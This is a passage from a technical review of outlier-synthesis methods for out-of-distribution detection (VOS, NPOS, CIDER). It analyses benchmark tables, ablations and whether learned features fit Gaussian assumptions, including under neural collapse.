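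VOS falls almost to chance on Deformable-DETR. Du and colleagues attribute this to the detector's irregular, non-Gaussian features, but the score may also contribute. Deformable-DETR learns a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, whereas the energy score belongs to a softmax over all classes. Du and colleagues exclude the plain energy score from this comparison for that reason but include VOS, whose test score is based on energy. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the Gaussian sampler or the score caused the poor result. With BDD-100k as ID data, VOS reached 77.33% on the same architecture, behind ordinary training with k-NN distance at 80.90%.

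### Known objects among the unknown

Montoya and colleagues found that the benchmark's OOD images contain known classes. Some show people or parts of people, and several show dining tables, a PASCAL VOC class, where the annotators had labelled only the cutlery and food. The benchmark therefore counts a correct detection of such a person as an error. Classification benchmarks have the same fault. *In or Out?* (2023) reports ID objects in more than half of the images sampled from two datasets commonly used as OOD data for ImageNet.

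Known objects in the OOD images limit the best possible result. If a share c of the boxes on these images show known objects, and they are scored like any other known object, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 − c/2 and an FPR95 of 0.95c. For c = 10%, the AUROC is 95% and the FPR95 is 9.5%.

The overlap seems small for BDD-100k, where Montoya and colleagues only removed images. They kept 1,873 images from COCO and 1,695 from OpenImages, which is 7 (0.4%) and 66 (3.7%) fewer than Du and colleagues report. The share of boxes removed could be higher, since an image with people in it is likely to produce several boxes. For PASCAL VOC, Montoya and colleagues also added images, so the number removed can't be worked out from the totals.

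Recent results also limit how large the overlap can be. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, report AUROCs of 91.5% and 94.5% on PASCAL VOC and 95.1% and 97.5% on BDD-100k. If overlapping objects score like other known objects, they can make up at most 5% of the OOD boxes in the test that gave 97.5%.

PLUM requires no training, and all four of its scores are higher than any that Du and colleagues report for VOS on the same ID dataset. It compares each box only with ID boxes that are the same size and touch the image border in the same way, because both properties affect the features. It also uses features from the last stage of the backbone, before the layers built for the known classes. Lee and colleagues argue that nothing requires those later layers to preserve the information that distinguishes an unknown object.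 VOS generates its outliers in later features, where this information may be lost.

### Objects without a box

The benchmark's metrics also leave out every unknown object that the detector ignores. Montoya and colleagues counted the OOD images on which Faster R-CNN drew no box at all:

| Training | VOC, OpenImages | VOC, COCO | BDD-100k, OpenImages | BDD-100k, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.43% | 35.81% | 59.23% | 45.27% |
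| VOS | 24.08% | 32.58% | 53.72% | 40.43% |

The OpenImages results for the ordinary BDD-100k detector therefore come from only about 41% of the images. VOS reduces the number of empty images in every column, consistent with the extra boxes that Du and colleagues found, but most of those images are still empty.

A detector can score better by missing objects. Suppose there are ten unknown objects. One detector draws boxes around two and flags both as unknown, so its false positive rate is 0%. Another draws boxes around eight and flags six, for a rate of 25%. The second detector flags three times as many unknown objects but ranks lower on the benchmark.

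In their revised benchmark, Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images and compared the boxes with the labelled unknown objects. They also divided the OOD images for PASCAL VOC into a near group, with objects such as foxes and leopards, and a far group. The BDD-100k sets form a third group, "farther". On average, the methods correctly identified about 14% of the unknown objects in the near sets. In the farther sets, methods based on the detector's outputs identified about 3%, and those based on features about 9%. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear trend across the three groups.

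This is the reverse of image classification, where near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. A detector trained on cats is likely to draw a box around a leopard, which can then be flagged using the OOD score, although the detector also mistakes such objects for known classes more often. Objects unlike any training class usually get no box. Montoya and colleagues set the confidence threshold to maximise accuracy on the known classes, and note that a lower threshold would produce more boxes and could reveal more unknown objects. Their recall figures also depend on complete labels, because a box around an unlabelled unknown object does not count as a success.

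## What classification benchmarks credit to the sampler

Image classifiers avoid the problem of missing boxes, because every test image gets a score. They also allow a direct comparison of the two samplers. On ImageNet-100, Tao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 19.16% for VOS and 5.76% for NPOS, and they attribute much of the improvement to non-parametric sampling. But NPOS also differs from VOS in its classification loss, outlier loss and test score. Two further runs in the same paper help to separate these effects.

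### Four combinations of sampler and loss

All four runs fine-tune the same layers of the same pretrained CLIP model. One of the extra runs, which Tao and colleagues call VOS+, combines the Gaussian sampler with the losses from NPOS. The other keeps the nearest-neighbour sampler but replaces the compact embedding loss with cross-entropy. The table gives the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets.

| Sampler | Cross-entropy | Compact embedding loss |
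|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 19.16% | 15.08% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 17.94% | 5.76% |

Changing the sampler while keeping cross-entropy lowers FPR95 by only 1.2 points, and changing the loss while keeping the Gaussian sampler lowers it by 4.1. Making both changes lowers it by 13.4 points, 8.1 more than the sum of the separate effects, so 60% of the gain depends on combining them. AUROC follows nearly the same pattern, rising by 0.06 points with the new sampler, 1.08 with the new loss and 3.05 with both.

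Tao and colleagues expected such a dependence, since they chose the compact loss partly to help the sampler. The noise scale could also explain it. They changed only the loss for the cross-entropy run, so the noise variance was presumably still 0.1, which they had chosen for features trained with the compact loss. Cross-entropy can produce features of a very different length, for which the same noise may be far too large or too small. Tuning the variance for cross-entropy might have improved on 17.94%.

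In the Gaussian row, moving from VOS to VOS+ changes the classification loss and also replaces VOS's energy-based outlier loss and test score with those of NPOS. The cleanest comparison is therefore within the compact-loss column, where only the sampler differs. There, the nearest-neighbour sampler is 9.3 points better.

The choice of sampler contributes less than the use of outliers itself. When Tao and colleagues trained with the compact loss and in effect no outliers, FPR95 was 32.68%. Gaussian outliers lowered it by 17.6 points, about two-thirds of the 26.9-point reduction from nearest-neighbour outliers.

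With cross-entropy, the outliers are hard to justify. An ordinary fine-tuned network has an FPR95 of 19.27% with the energy score and 17.91% with k-NN distance, almost the same as the networks trained with outliers from the Gaussian sampler (19.16%) and the nearest-neighbour sampler (17.94%). The nearest-neighbour outliers may still have changed their network a great deal. If Tao and colleagues scored that network by its largest softmax probability, as in NPOS, the fair baseline is the ordinary network with the same score, which has an FPR95 of 41.87%. But scoring the ordinary network by k-NN distance instead gives about the same improvement without any outliers.

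### How much the runs vary

Over five repeated runs, NPOS averaged 7.43% with a standard deviation of 0.8, and VOS averaged 18.26% with a standard deviation of 1.1. NPOS's headline result of 5.76% is better than its average and probably comes from a separate run. With a standard deviation of 0.8, none of the five runs could be more than 1.6 points from their mean, and 5.76% is 1.67 points below it, although rounding could account for the difference.

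Using the averages reduces the gap between NPOS and VOS from 13.4 points to 10.8, which is still about ten times the standard deviation of either method. The conclusion about the combination also holds, since the share of the gain that requires both changes rises to about two-thirds when the averages replace the two corresponding cells of the table. This share is approximate because the other two cells have no repeated runs.

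Tuning may matter more than random variation. The 5.76% comes from the settings that did best on the test data, and some other settings gave an FPR95 above 13%. Tao and colleagues report no similar search for VOS+, so its 15.08% comes from a single configuration. This difference in tuning could account for some of the 9.3-point gap between the samplers.

### From 100 classes to 1,000

Tao and colleagues repeated the CLIP experiment on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Each cell in the next table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, in per cent. The iNaturalist test images show plants, while SUN and Places show mainly scenes.

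| OOD data | No outliers, k-NN distance | Gaussian sampler, compact loss | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 29.17 / 94.52 | 28.99 / 94.62 | 16.58 / 96.19 |
| SUN | 35.62 / 92.67 | 36.88 / 92.57 | 43.77 / 90.44 |
| Places | 39.61 / 91.02 | 38.39 / 91.23 | 45.27 / 89.44 |
| Textures | 64.35 / 85.67 | 61.02 / 86.33 | 46.12 / 88.80 |
| Average | 42.19 / 90.97 | 41.32 / 91.19 | 37.93 / 91.22 |

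The nearest-neighbour sampler's advantage in average AUROC is now 0.03 points, which is negligible given that the standard deviation of AUROC on ImageNet-100 was 0.6 for NPOS and 0.7 for VOS. NPOS still leads by 3.4 points in average FPR95, but it is better on plants and textures and worse on both sets of scenes. A user who mainly expected unfamiliar scenes would do better with the Gaussian sampler, or with k-NN distance and no virtual outliers.

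The original CLIP model, without any fine-tuning on ImageNet, is also close, with an average AUROC of 90.62%. Fine-tuning does raise its accuracy on the known classes from 68.53% to over 79%.

The smaller gain could be due to 1,000 classes leaving less empty space between them. The outlier phase also takes up a larger share of training, the last 40 of 60 epochs instead of the last 10 of 20. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

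### Networks trained from scratch

CLIP was pretrained on a very large number of images, perhaps including many that resemble the OOD data, so Tao and colleagues also trained ResNets from scratch. Each cell again gives average FPR95 and AUROC.

| ID data | Energy score | k-NN distance | VOS | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.02 / 93.05 | 30.77 / 94.15 | 27.88 / 94.10 | 10.16 / 95.22 |
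| CIFAR-100 | 77.96 / 78.32 | 76.47 / 77.08 | 68.18 / 78.95 | 40.77 / 89.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 70.05 / 84.31 | 50.09 / 88.07 | 56.99 / 88.65 | 31.13 / 93.93 |

VOS improves on the energy score for all three datasets, but k-NN distance on an ordinary network comes close to VOS on CIFAR-10 and has a lower FPR95 on ImageNet-100. NPOS has the lowest FPR95 and the highest AUROC in every row. On CIFAR-10, it leads VOS by 17.7 points in FPR95 but only 1.1 in AUROC.

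These results do not isolate the sampler's effect, because there is no VOS+ run. The training schedules also differ. Tao and colleagues trained NPOS for 500 epochs but trained the networks used for the energy score and k-NN distance for 100, with a lower initial learning rate on the CIFAR datasets. Longer training alone could improve the features.

The ImageNet-100 result also looks different in a later experiment. *Dream the Impossible* (2023), from the same research group, proposes turning sampled features into images and includes VOS and NPOS as baselines. The experiment uses a ResNet-34 instead of a ResNet-101, and Du lists a different random selection of ImageNet classes for it. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

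| Method | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 32.50 | 50.80 | 47.60 | 63.80 | 48.68 |
| k-NN distance | 28.67 | 65.83 | 58.08 | 12.92 | 41.38 |
| VOS | 43.00 | 47.60 | 39.40 | 66.10 | 49.02 |
| NPOS | 53.84 | 59.66 | 53.54 | 8.98 | 44.00 |

NPOS beats VOS on average only because of Textures, where its FPR95 is 57 points lower. On each of the other three datasets, its FPR95 is at least 10 points higher. Its result on iNaturalist, 53.84%, is also much higher than the 19.49% that Tao and colleagues reported. VOS is no better than the energy score on average, and k-NN distance on an ordinary network beats both VOS and NPOS.

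k-NN distance shows a similar pattern to NPOS, with very good results on textures and weaker ones on scenes. This suggests that much of what NPOS gains here comes from using directions and distances in feature space, which an ordinary network with a k-NN score can also do.

### CIDER: compact features without outliers

If compact features explain much of NPOS's success, a network trained for them without any outliers should do well too. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces such a method, called CIDER. A small extra network, the projection head, maps the penultimate feature to a vector of 128 numbers, which CIDER rescales to length one. Two losses shape these vectors.

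The compactness loss pulls each vector towards the prototype of its class, in much the same way as the compact embedding loss in NPOS. The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart:

L_dis = (1/C) Σᵢ log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(μᵢ·μⱼ/τ) ],

where C is the number of classes, μᵢ is the prototype of class i and τ is the temperature, set to 0.1. With only two classes, the formula reduces to the cosine between the prototypes divided by τ. The loss is then 5 if they are 60° apart, 0 at 90° and −5 at 120°. The total loss is L_dis plus twice the compactness loss.

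Ming and colleagues reason that an unfamiliar object often lies between known classes, as a fox lies between cats and dogs, so moving the known classes apart leaves more room for it. At test time, CIDER scores an image by its k-NN distance to the training vectors, without a model of OOD data.

The next table compares the FPR95, in per cent, of CIDER and the outlier methods on CIFAR-100. All the experiments use a ResNet-34 and OOD datasets with the same names, but they come from three papers, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

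| Method | Experiment by | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | Ming and colleagues | 66.91 | 81.41 | 59.77 | 66.52 | 79.01 | 70.72 |
| CIDER | Ming and colleagues | 23.09 | 79.63 | 16.16 | 71.68 | 43.87 | 46.89 |
| Energy score | Tao and colleagues | 89.15 | 44.15 | 81.85 | 90.35 | 84.30 | 77.96 |
| VOS | Tao and colleagues | 76.55 | 29.95 | 75.61 | 83.64 | 76.94 | 68.18 |
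| NPOS | Tao and colleagues | 17.98 | 80.41 | 28.90 | 43.50 | 33.07 | 40.77 |
| VOS | *Dream the Impossible* | 78.50 | 84.55 | 59.05 | 72.45 | 75.35 | 73.98 |
| NPOS | *Dream the Impossible* | 11.14 | 79.08 | 56.27 | 51.72 | 35.20 | 46.68 |

CIDER's average is 24 points below the energy score's, close to the 27-point gap between VOS and NPOS in both papers that compare them. It matches one of the two NPOS results and is six points worse than the other. CIDER and NPOS share most of their training recipe on CIFAR-100, including 500 epochs, the same initial learning rate and temperature, and moving-average prototypes. Most of NPOS's advantage over VOS on this dataset can therefore be obtained without sampling outliers. The outliers may account for the rest, especially on iSUN, where the two NPOS results are about 20 and 28 points better than CIDER's.

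The most striking reversal in the NPOS paper is on Places365, where VOS has an FPR95 of 29.95% and NPOS has 80.41%, but it is probably not real. In *Dream the Impossible*, VOS has 84.55% on the same pair of datasets. The energy score has the same discrepancy, with 44.15% in the experiment by Tao and colleagues and 81.41% in the one by Ming and colleagues. The Places365 and LSUN values may be swapped for some of the baselines, in which case VOS would have 75.61% on Places365. The printed average for VOS, 68.18%, also doesn't match its row, whose five values average 68.54%.

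Even without the reversal, NPOS has no clear advantage on Places365. In *Dream the Impossible* it has a better FPR95 than VOS but a worse AUROC, at 71.30% against 75.85%. CIDER and NPOS have almost the same Places365 AUROC in their original papers, 73.43% and 73.74%. The energy score on an ordinary network is higher, at 76.37% in the experiment by Ming and colleagues. The weakness on scenes therefore seems to come from the compact features rather than from the outliers.

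### Results under a common protocol

The papers that propose these methods test mainly on far-OOD data. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also tested on near-OOD data, trained three networks per method, and used separate validation images to choose settings and checkpoints. They excluded a resized version of LSUN, which Tao and colleagues list among their test sets, because its images contain obvious artefacts that make detection easy. Two of the VOS and NPOS authors, Du and Li, also worked on the benchmark, but most of its authors come from other groups.

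The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18 networks. ImageNet-200 is a selection of 200 ImageNet classes. Outlier Exposure trains on real images from classes that do not overlap with the test classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near (%) | CIFAR-100, near (%) | ImageNet-200, near (%) | ImageNet-200, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 88.03 | 80.27 | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| Energy score | 87.58 | 80.91 | 82.50 | 90.86 |
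| VOS | 87.70 | 80.93 | 82.51 | 91.00 |
| CIDER | 90.71 | 73.10 | 80.58 | 90.66 |
| NPOS | 89.78 | 78.35 | 79.40 | 94.49 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.82 | 88.30 | 84.84 | 89.02 |

On near-OOD data, the AUROC of VOS is within 0.12 points of the energy score's for all three ID datasets. The difference is smaller than VOS's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about equal to it on ImageNet-200. Since the VOS score is also based on energy, training with the Gaussian outliers had no measurable effect on near-OOD detection. The clearest gain is on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where VOS has an AUROC of 81.32%, compared with 79.77% for the energy score.

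NPOS has a more mixed record. On CIFAR-10 it beats VOS by two points, but CIDER beats NPOS by almost a point, and k-NN distance on an ordinary network reaches 90.64%. On CIFAR-100 NPOS beats CIDER by five points, but both are behind the energy score. On ImageNet-200 NPOS has the highest far-OOD AUROC of any method in the main comparison that uses no real outlier images, but its near-OOD AUROC is four points below that of the simplest score, the largest softmax probability.

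The comparison with CIDER shows that sampled outliers are not necessary to reach NPOS's level of performance on CIFAR-10. It can't measure how much they contribute to NPOS, because CIDER also has a dispersion loss and a different test score. NPOS's five-point lead on CIFAR-100 could come from the outliers, or CIDER's dispersion loss could hurt its performance with 100 classes. Running NPOS on this benchmark without its outlier loss would answer the question, but Zhang and colleagues did not include such a run.

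Training on outliers, as Outlier Exposure does, can improve near-OOD detection much more than VOS or NPOS do. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure scores more than seven points higher than VOS. Zhang and colleagues attribute this lead to the similarity between its training outliers and one of the near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD data for ImageNet-200, where the training outliers are less similar to the test images, it does worse than VOS and NPOS.

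Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to train VOS and NPOS on the full ImageNet dataset. On ImageNet, they found that methods that change only the score computed at test time generally did better than methods that change training. More recent results do not settle the ranking either. When *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* re-ran VOS, NPOS and CIDER, the lowest average FPR95 of the three came from NPOS on CIFAR-10, CIDER on CIFAR-100 and VOS on ImageNet.

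### Outliers on top of frozen features

In all these experiments, NPOS and VOS train different encoders, so both their features and their outliers differ. Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in features in *OpenCIL*, a study of class-incremental learning, which is a form of continual learning. They froze the network's encoder and classifier to protect what the network had already learned, and used VOS or NPOS only to train an additional classifier on the frozen features for ten epochs.

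The next table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over six OOD datasets and all learning steps. iCaRL, BiC, WA and FOSTER are ways of training the underlying network.

| ID data | Network | Energy score | VOS | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | iCaRL | 70.35 | 72.31 | 73.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | BiC | 69.76 | 66.66 | 67.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | WA | 73.03 | 68.49 | 74.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | FOSTER | 75.76 | 74.58 | 75.91 |
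| ImageNet | iCaRL | 65.64 | 66.28 | 68.12 |
| ImageNet | BiC | 70.16 | 66.67 | 70.42 |
| ImageNet | WA | 66.57 | 65.41 | 68.00 |
| ImageNet | FOSTER | 69.39 | 68.98 | 70.32 |

NPOS beats VOS in all eight rows, by 2.2 points on average. But VOS does worse than the energy score of the original classifier in six rows, so beating VOS doesn't show much. NPOS beats the energy score in seven rows, but its average gain over all eight is only 0.8 points. AugMix, a data augmentation method that uses no outliers, beats NPOS in four of the eight rows under the same fine-tuning procedure.

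A gain this small is expected if NPOS's outliers help mainly by changing the encoder, which Miao and colleagues froze. NPOS's consistent lead over VOS may then come from its different classification loss rather than from where its outliers lie. Miao and colleagues did not test the Gaussian sampler with the NPOS loss, so their benchmark cannot separate the two effects.

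## Whether learned features have the assumed shape

The benchmarks do not show whether VOS loses to NPOS because its Gaussians fit badly. A more direct test is to compare real features with the assumed distribution. In VOS, Du and colleagues assume that the features of each class form a single ellipsoidal cluster, that these ellipsoids have the same size, shape and orientation, and that features far from the mean are as rare as a Gaussian predicts. NPOS drops these assumptions but relies on distances between normalised features, which have their own problems in high dimensions.

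### The argument from softmax

The theoretical case for the Gaussian model is older than VOS. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical method that fits a Gaussian to each class and picks the most probable class for each input. Suppose class k has mean μₖ and frequency πₖ, and all classes share the covariance S. The log of the class frequency times the density at a feature h is then

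hᵀS⁻¹μₖ − ½ μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ + c(h).

The term c(h) contains −½ hᵀS⁻¹h and is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is a linear layer with weight vector S⁻¹μₖ and bias −½ μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore give the same kind of classifier that most neural networks use as their final layer. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic term would not cancel.

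Lee and colleagues conclude that the features of a trained softmax network "might also follow the class-conditional Gaussian distribution". The "might" is necessary because Gaussian class densities can produce a softmax but are not the only densities that do. Any other function could replace c(h) without changing the softmax, as long as the resulting class densities are valid.

For example, take two equally common classes with a single feature h. If they are Gaussians with variance 1 and means 1 and −1, the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−2h)). Replacing the Gaussians with the densities ¾e^(−2|h|+h) and ¾e^(−2|h|−h) leaves this probability unchanged at every h, so the same classifier is optimal for both pairs. But the share of first-class features that exceed 5 rises from 0.003% to 0.5%, a factor of about 160. Softmax depends on the ratios between class densities, whereas finding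 sparse regions requires the densities themselves, including c(h).

### Accuracy tests and cluster plots

Lee and colleagues also tested the model by assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. This matched the softmax accuracy of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The result shows that the fitted means and covariance separate the classes well. It doesn't show that each class has one cluster, because a class with two clumps passes the test if both are closer to their own class mean than to any other. The test is also insensitive to the tails, since a feature can be far from every mean and still be closest to the right one.

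With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance of the last features had an FPR95 of 45.5% and an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 67.5% and 89.9% for the largest softmax probability. Adding a small perturbation to the input and combining several layers improved the Mahalanobis results to 3.6% and 99.1%. More than half of the AUROC gain over softmax came from these additions, so the final result is weak evidence that the penultimate features are Gaussian. Mahalanobis distance also did better than Euclidean distance to the class means, which supports ellipsoidal rather than spherical class clusters.

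Both papers include plots in which the classes form separate clusters. Lee and colleagues used t-SNE for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and Du and colleagues used UMAP for ten of the twenty PASCAL VOC classes. These algorithms place high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, but they distort the sizes and shapes of clusters and the distances between them. t-SNE adapts its scale to the local density, so a compact class and a broad one can look equally large. The plots suggest the classes are separate, but they can't show whether the other assumptions hold.

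### Feature lengths and tails

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the assumptions on large ImageNet classifiers. Their main example is SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024-dimensional features and an accuracy of 87.1%. They fitted the class means and shared covariance, drew artificial features from the resulting Gaussians, and compared their norms (Euclidean lengths) with those of the real features.

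The norm of a Gaussian feature can be predicted precisely. Let λᵢ be the variances along the principal directions of S and μᵢ the coordinates of a class mean along them. The squared norm has mean Σλᵢ + Σμᵢ² and variance 2Σλᵢ² + 4Σλᵢμᵢ². With 1,024 variances of 1 and a class mean of length 32, the norm is about 45, with a standard deviation of only 0.9, or 2%. The norm varies more if a few directions hold most of the variance, but the artificial features account for this because they use the fitted covariance.

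The norms of the artificial features varied little within each class. Those of the real features varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. The variation between classes is also evidence against the assumption that all classes share a covariance. The artificial and real features have the same class means, so if a class's average squared norm differs between them, the total variance of its real features must differ from that of the shared covariance.

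Müller and Hein then subtracted the class means and compared the quantiles of the remaining deviations along three directions with those of a Gaussian. For SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3-B, extreme deviations were much more common than under a Gaussian. This comparison pools all classes, so unequal class variances could produce heavy tails even if each class were Gaussian. For example, if half the classes have variance 0.25 and half 1.75, the pooled variance is 1, but values more than 4 standard deviations from the mean are about 20 times as common as in a single Gaussian. The variation of the norms within each class is better evidence against Gaussian classes.

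If the features had heavy tails, many real features would lie beyond the virtual outliers. In 1,024 dimensions, the virtual outliers lie at a Mahalanobis distance of only 34.7, compared with 32.0 for an ordinary draw. Under the Gaussian model, this distance varies by about 2% from draw to draw, so almost no real features would lie beyond 34.7. If it varied by 10% instead, about a fifth of them would.

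### One covariance for all classes

Müller and Hein tested whether the classes share a covariance. They rescaled the features so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction, then measured how much each class's variance differs from 1 in random directions. Their score is the square of this difference, averaged over directions and classes, so 0 means a perfect match.

The next table gives this score and the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 on NINCO, a set of OOD images that its creators screened to exclude ImageNet objects. "Normalised" means that Müller and Hein scaled every feature to length one before fitting the model.

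| Network | Variance mismatch | Mismatch, normalised | FPR95 (%) | FPR95, normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7 | 23.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2 | 31.3 |

The square root of the score gives the typical relative difference, which is 51% for SwinV2-B and 22% for the augreg network. Sampling error can't explain even the lower figure. If the features were Gaussian, sampling error with about 1,300 images per class would produce a score of only about 0.0015, which is a difference of about 4%.

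Each random direction mixes all the principal directions, so differences that cancel out between directions hardly affect the score. A high score therefore usually means that some classes are broader or narrower overall, unless their variance in a few directions is hundreds of times the shared variance. Overall differences in breadth are the most harmful mismatch for VOS. If a class has 51% more variance than the shared model in all 1,024 directions, its features typically lie at a distance of 39.3, well beyond the outlier at 34.7. With 22% more variance, the typical distance is 35.4, still beyond the outlier.

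The augreg network shows that learned features can be nearly Gaussian. It was trained with carefully chosen augmentation and regularisation, and its feature norms vary about as much as the Gaussian model predicts. The augreg2 network has the same architecture and starts from the same pretrained weights, but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentation. It is slightly more accurate, yet its feature norms vary strongly and its FPR95 is more than twice as high. Details of training can therefore change the shape of the features with little change in accuracy.

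Müller and Hein attribute the Mahalanobis detector's failures to violations of its assumptions. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets for 41 of their 44 networks, which supports this explanation. But the mismatch score alone is a poor predictor of FPR95. Without normalisation, ConvNeXtV2-B has less than half the FPR95 of augreg2, despite its higher mismatch score.

The shared covariance also affects which known classes the detector rejects. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the SwinV2-B detector rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, or 728 after normalisation. If Müller and Hein used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, rejecting 5% of them at random would affect about 923 classes, so the rejections are concentrated in certain classes even after normalisation. Separate covariances are not an easy solution, since attempts to use more flexible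 Gaussian mixtures as detectors for existing ImageNet networks have so far been unsuccessful, according to Müller and Hein.

These measurements come from ordinary classifiers, mostly large pretrained ones, not from networks trained with VOS. The problem may be smaller for the networks in the VOS experiments. On CIFAR-100, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1% for eight networks, but only from 76.6% to 74.5% for a ResNet-34.

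### The empty centre of a Gaussian

A Gaussian density is highest at the mean, so a detector based on it also accepts points that are closer to the mean than the shell where the real features lie. Müller and Hein rescaled the OOD features of SwinV2-B and found that the detector rejected all of them at twice their original length but accepted all of them at half their original length. It also accepted the zero vector.

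This can happen even if the classes are well separated. If every class mean is at a Mahalanobis distance of 15 from the origin, the classifier can be almost perfect, yet a typical real feature is 32 from its class mean, more than twice as far as the origin is. VOS doesn't correct this because it keeps the draw farthest from the mean, so its outliers never train the network to reject points inside the shell of real features.

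### A poor detector can be a useful sampler

Du and colleagues included the Mahalanobis detector among their baselines, which indirectly tests the Gaussian model on the datasets they used for VOS. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The OOD data is COCO for the two object detectors, and the CIFAR-10 result is an average over six OOD datasets.

| ID data and network | Mahalanobis | Energy score | VOS | Gain of VOS over energy |
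|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | 59.25 | 83.69 | 88.70 | 5.01 |
| BDD-100k, ResNet-50 | 84.92 | 77.48 | 86.87 | 9.39 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 93.27 | 91.88 | 94.06 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 87.12 | 94.51 | 95.33 | 0.82 |

On PASCAL VOC, the Mahalanobis detector is barely better than chance overall, and its FPR95 of 96.46% is worse than the 95% of a random score. The 5% of ID boxes farthest from their class means must therefore be farther out than almost all the OOD boxes. This would happen if the ID features had heavy tails or if some classes were much broader than others. This result isn't enough to tell which assumption fails.

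VOS still does well on PASCAL VOC, and a bad detector need not imply a bad sampler. The detector multiplies deviations by S⁻¹, which magnifies errors in directions with little variance. If the true standard deviation in one direction is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, the detector doubles every deviation in that direction, but the sampler's draws are too narrow by only 0.01. The detector also has to rank every test input correctly, whereas the sampler only has to supply points from which the network can learn something useful. At test time, VOS uses the energy, which depends on trained weights, and VOS training also changes the features.

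The quality of the fit may still matter. In both pairs of rows, one for object detection and one for CIFAR-10, VOS gains more where the Mahalanobis detector does better. The energy score is also lower in those rows, which leaves more room for improvement, but VOS also removes a larger share of the energy score's shortfall from a perfect AUROC there: 42% on BDD-100k against 31% on PASCAL VOC, and 27% on WideResNet against 15% on DenseNet. Two pairs are too few to establish a relationship.

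### When classes shrink to points

Training changes the shape of the features. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a classifier labels practically every training image correctly. They trained three families of networks on seven datasets and found the same pattern, which they call neural collapse. The features of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means become equally long and equally far apart. The weight vectors of the last layer align with the class means, and the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

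"Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training" measured the same within-class covariance as S in VOS, but computed it from the whole training set instead of a queue. The ratio of this covariance to the covariance of the class means kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. In the limit, S is zero and the Gaussian density no longer exists.

Before that point, the outliers move closer to the class means as the data contracts, because the fitted covariance sets their spread. Suppose two class means are 10 apart and the features have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 1,024 directions. A typical feature is 3.2 from its class mean, and an outlier is 3.5 from it. After a tenfold contraction, these distances are 0.32 and 0.35, while the means are still 10 apart. The outlier is still 8% farther from the mean than a typical feature, but nearly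 all the space between the classes now contains neither data nor outliers.

The outliers also become harder to separate from real features by energy. The difference in energy between two points is at most the distance between them times the length of the longest weight vector in the last layer. If the distances shrink tenfold, keeping the same uncertainty loss requires weights about ten times as large or a function φ about ten times as steep.

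The 0.0001 that pytorch-ood adds to the diagonal of S would eventually stop the outliers from moving closer to the class mean. When the real standard deviation is 0.01 in each direction, the added term doubles the variance, and the outlier lies 53% farther out than a typical feature instead of 8%. If the features collapse completely, the outlier stays about 0.35 from the mean in 1,024 dimensions. The sampler is then adding isotropic noise of a fixed size to the class mean, and the fitted covariance has no effect.

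NPOS has the opposite problem because its noise has a fixed variance. As the classes contract during training, the noise grows relative to the spread of the data, so the same setting could place outliers near the edge of a class early on and far outside it later.

How far collapse goes in the VOS and NPOS experiments is unknown. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a matter of degree and reports that it begins before the training error reaches zero. Papyan and colleagues used balanced classes and no data augmentation, and trained for 300 or 350 epochs. NPOS networks trained from scratch run for 500 epochs with a loss designed to make classes compact, which should encourage collapse. Augmentation probably slows collapse, because the network has to fit many versions of each image. Class sizes in detection datasets are very uneven, so the class means may not form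 the symmetrical arrangement there.

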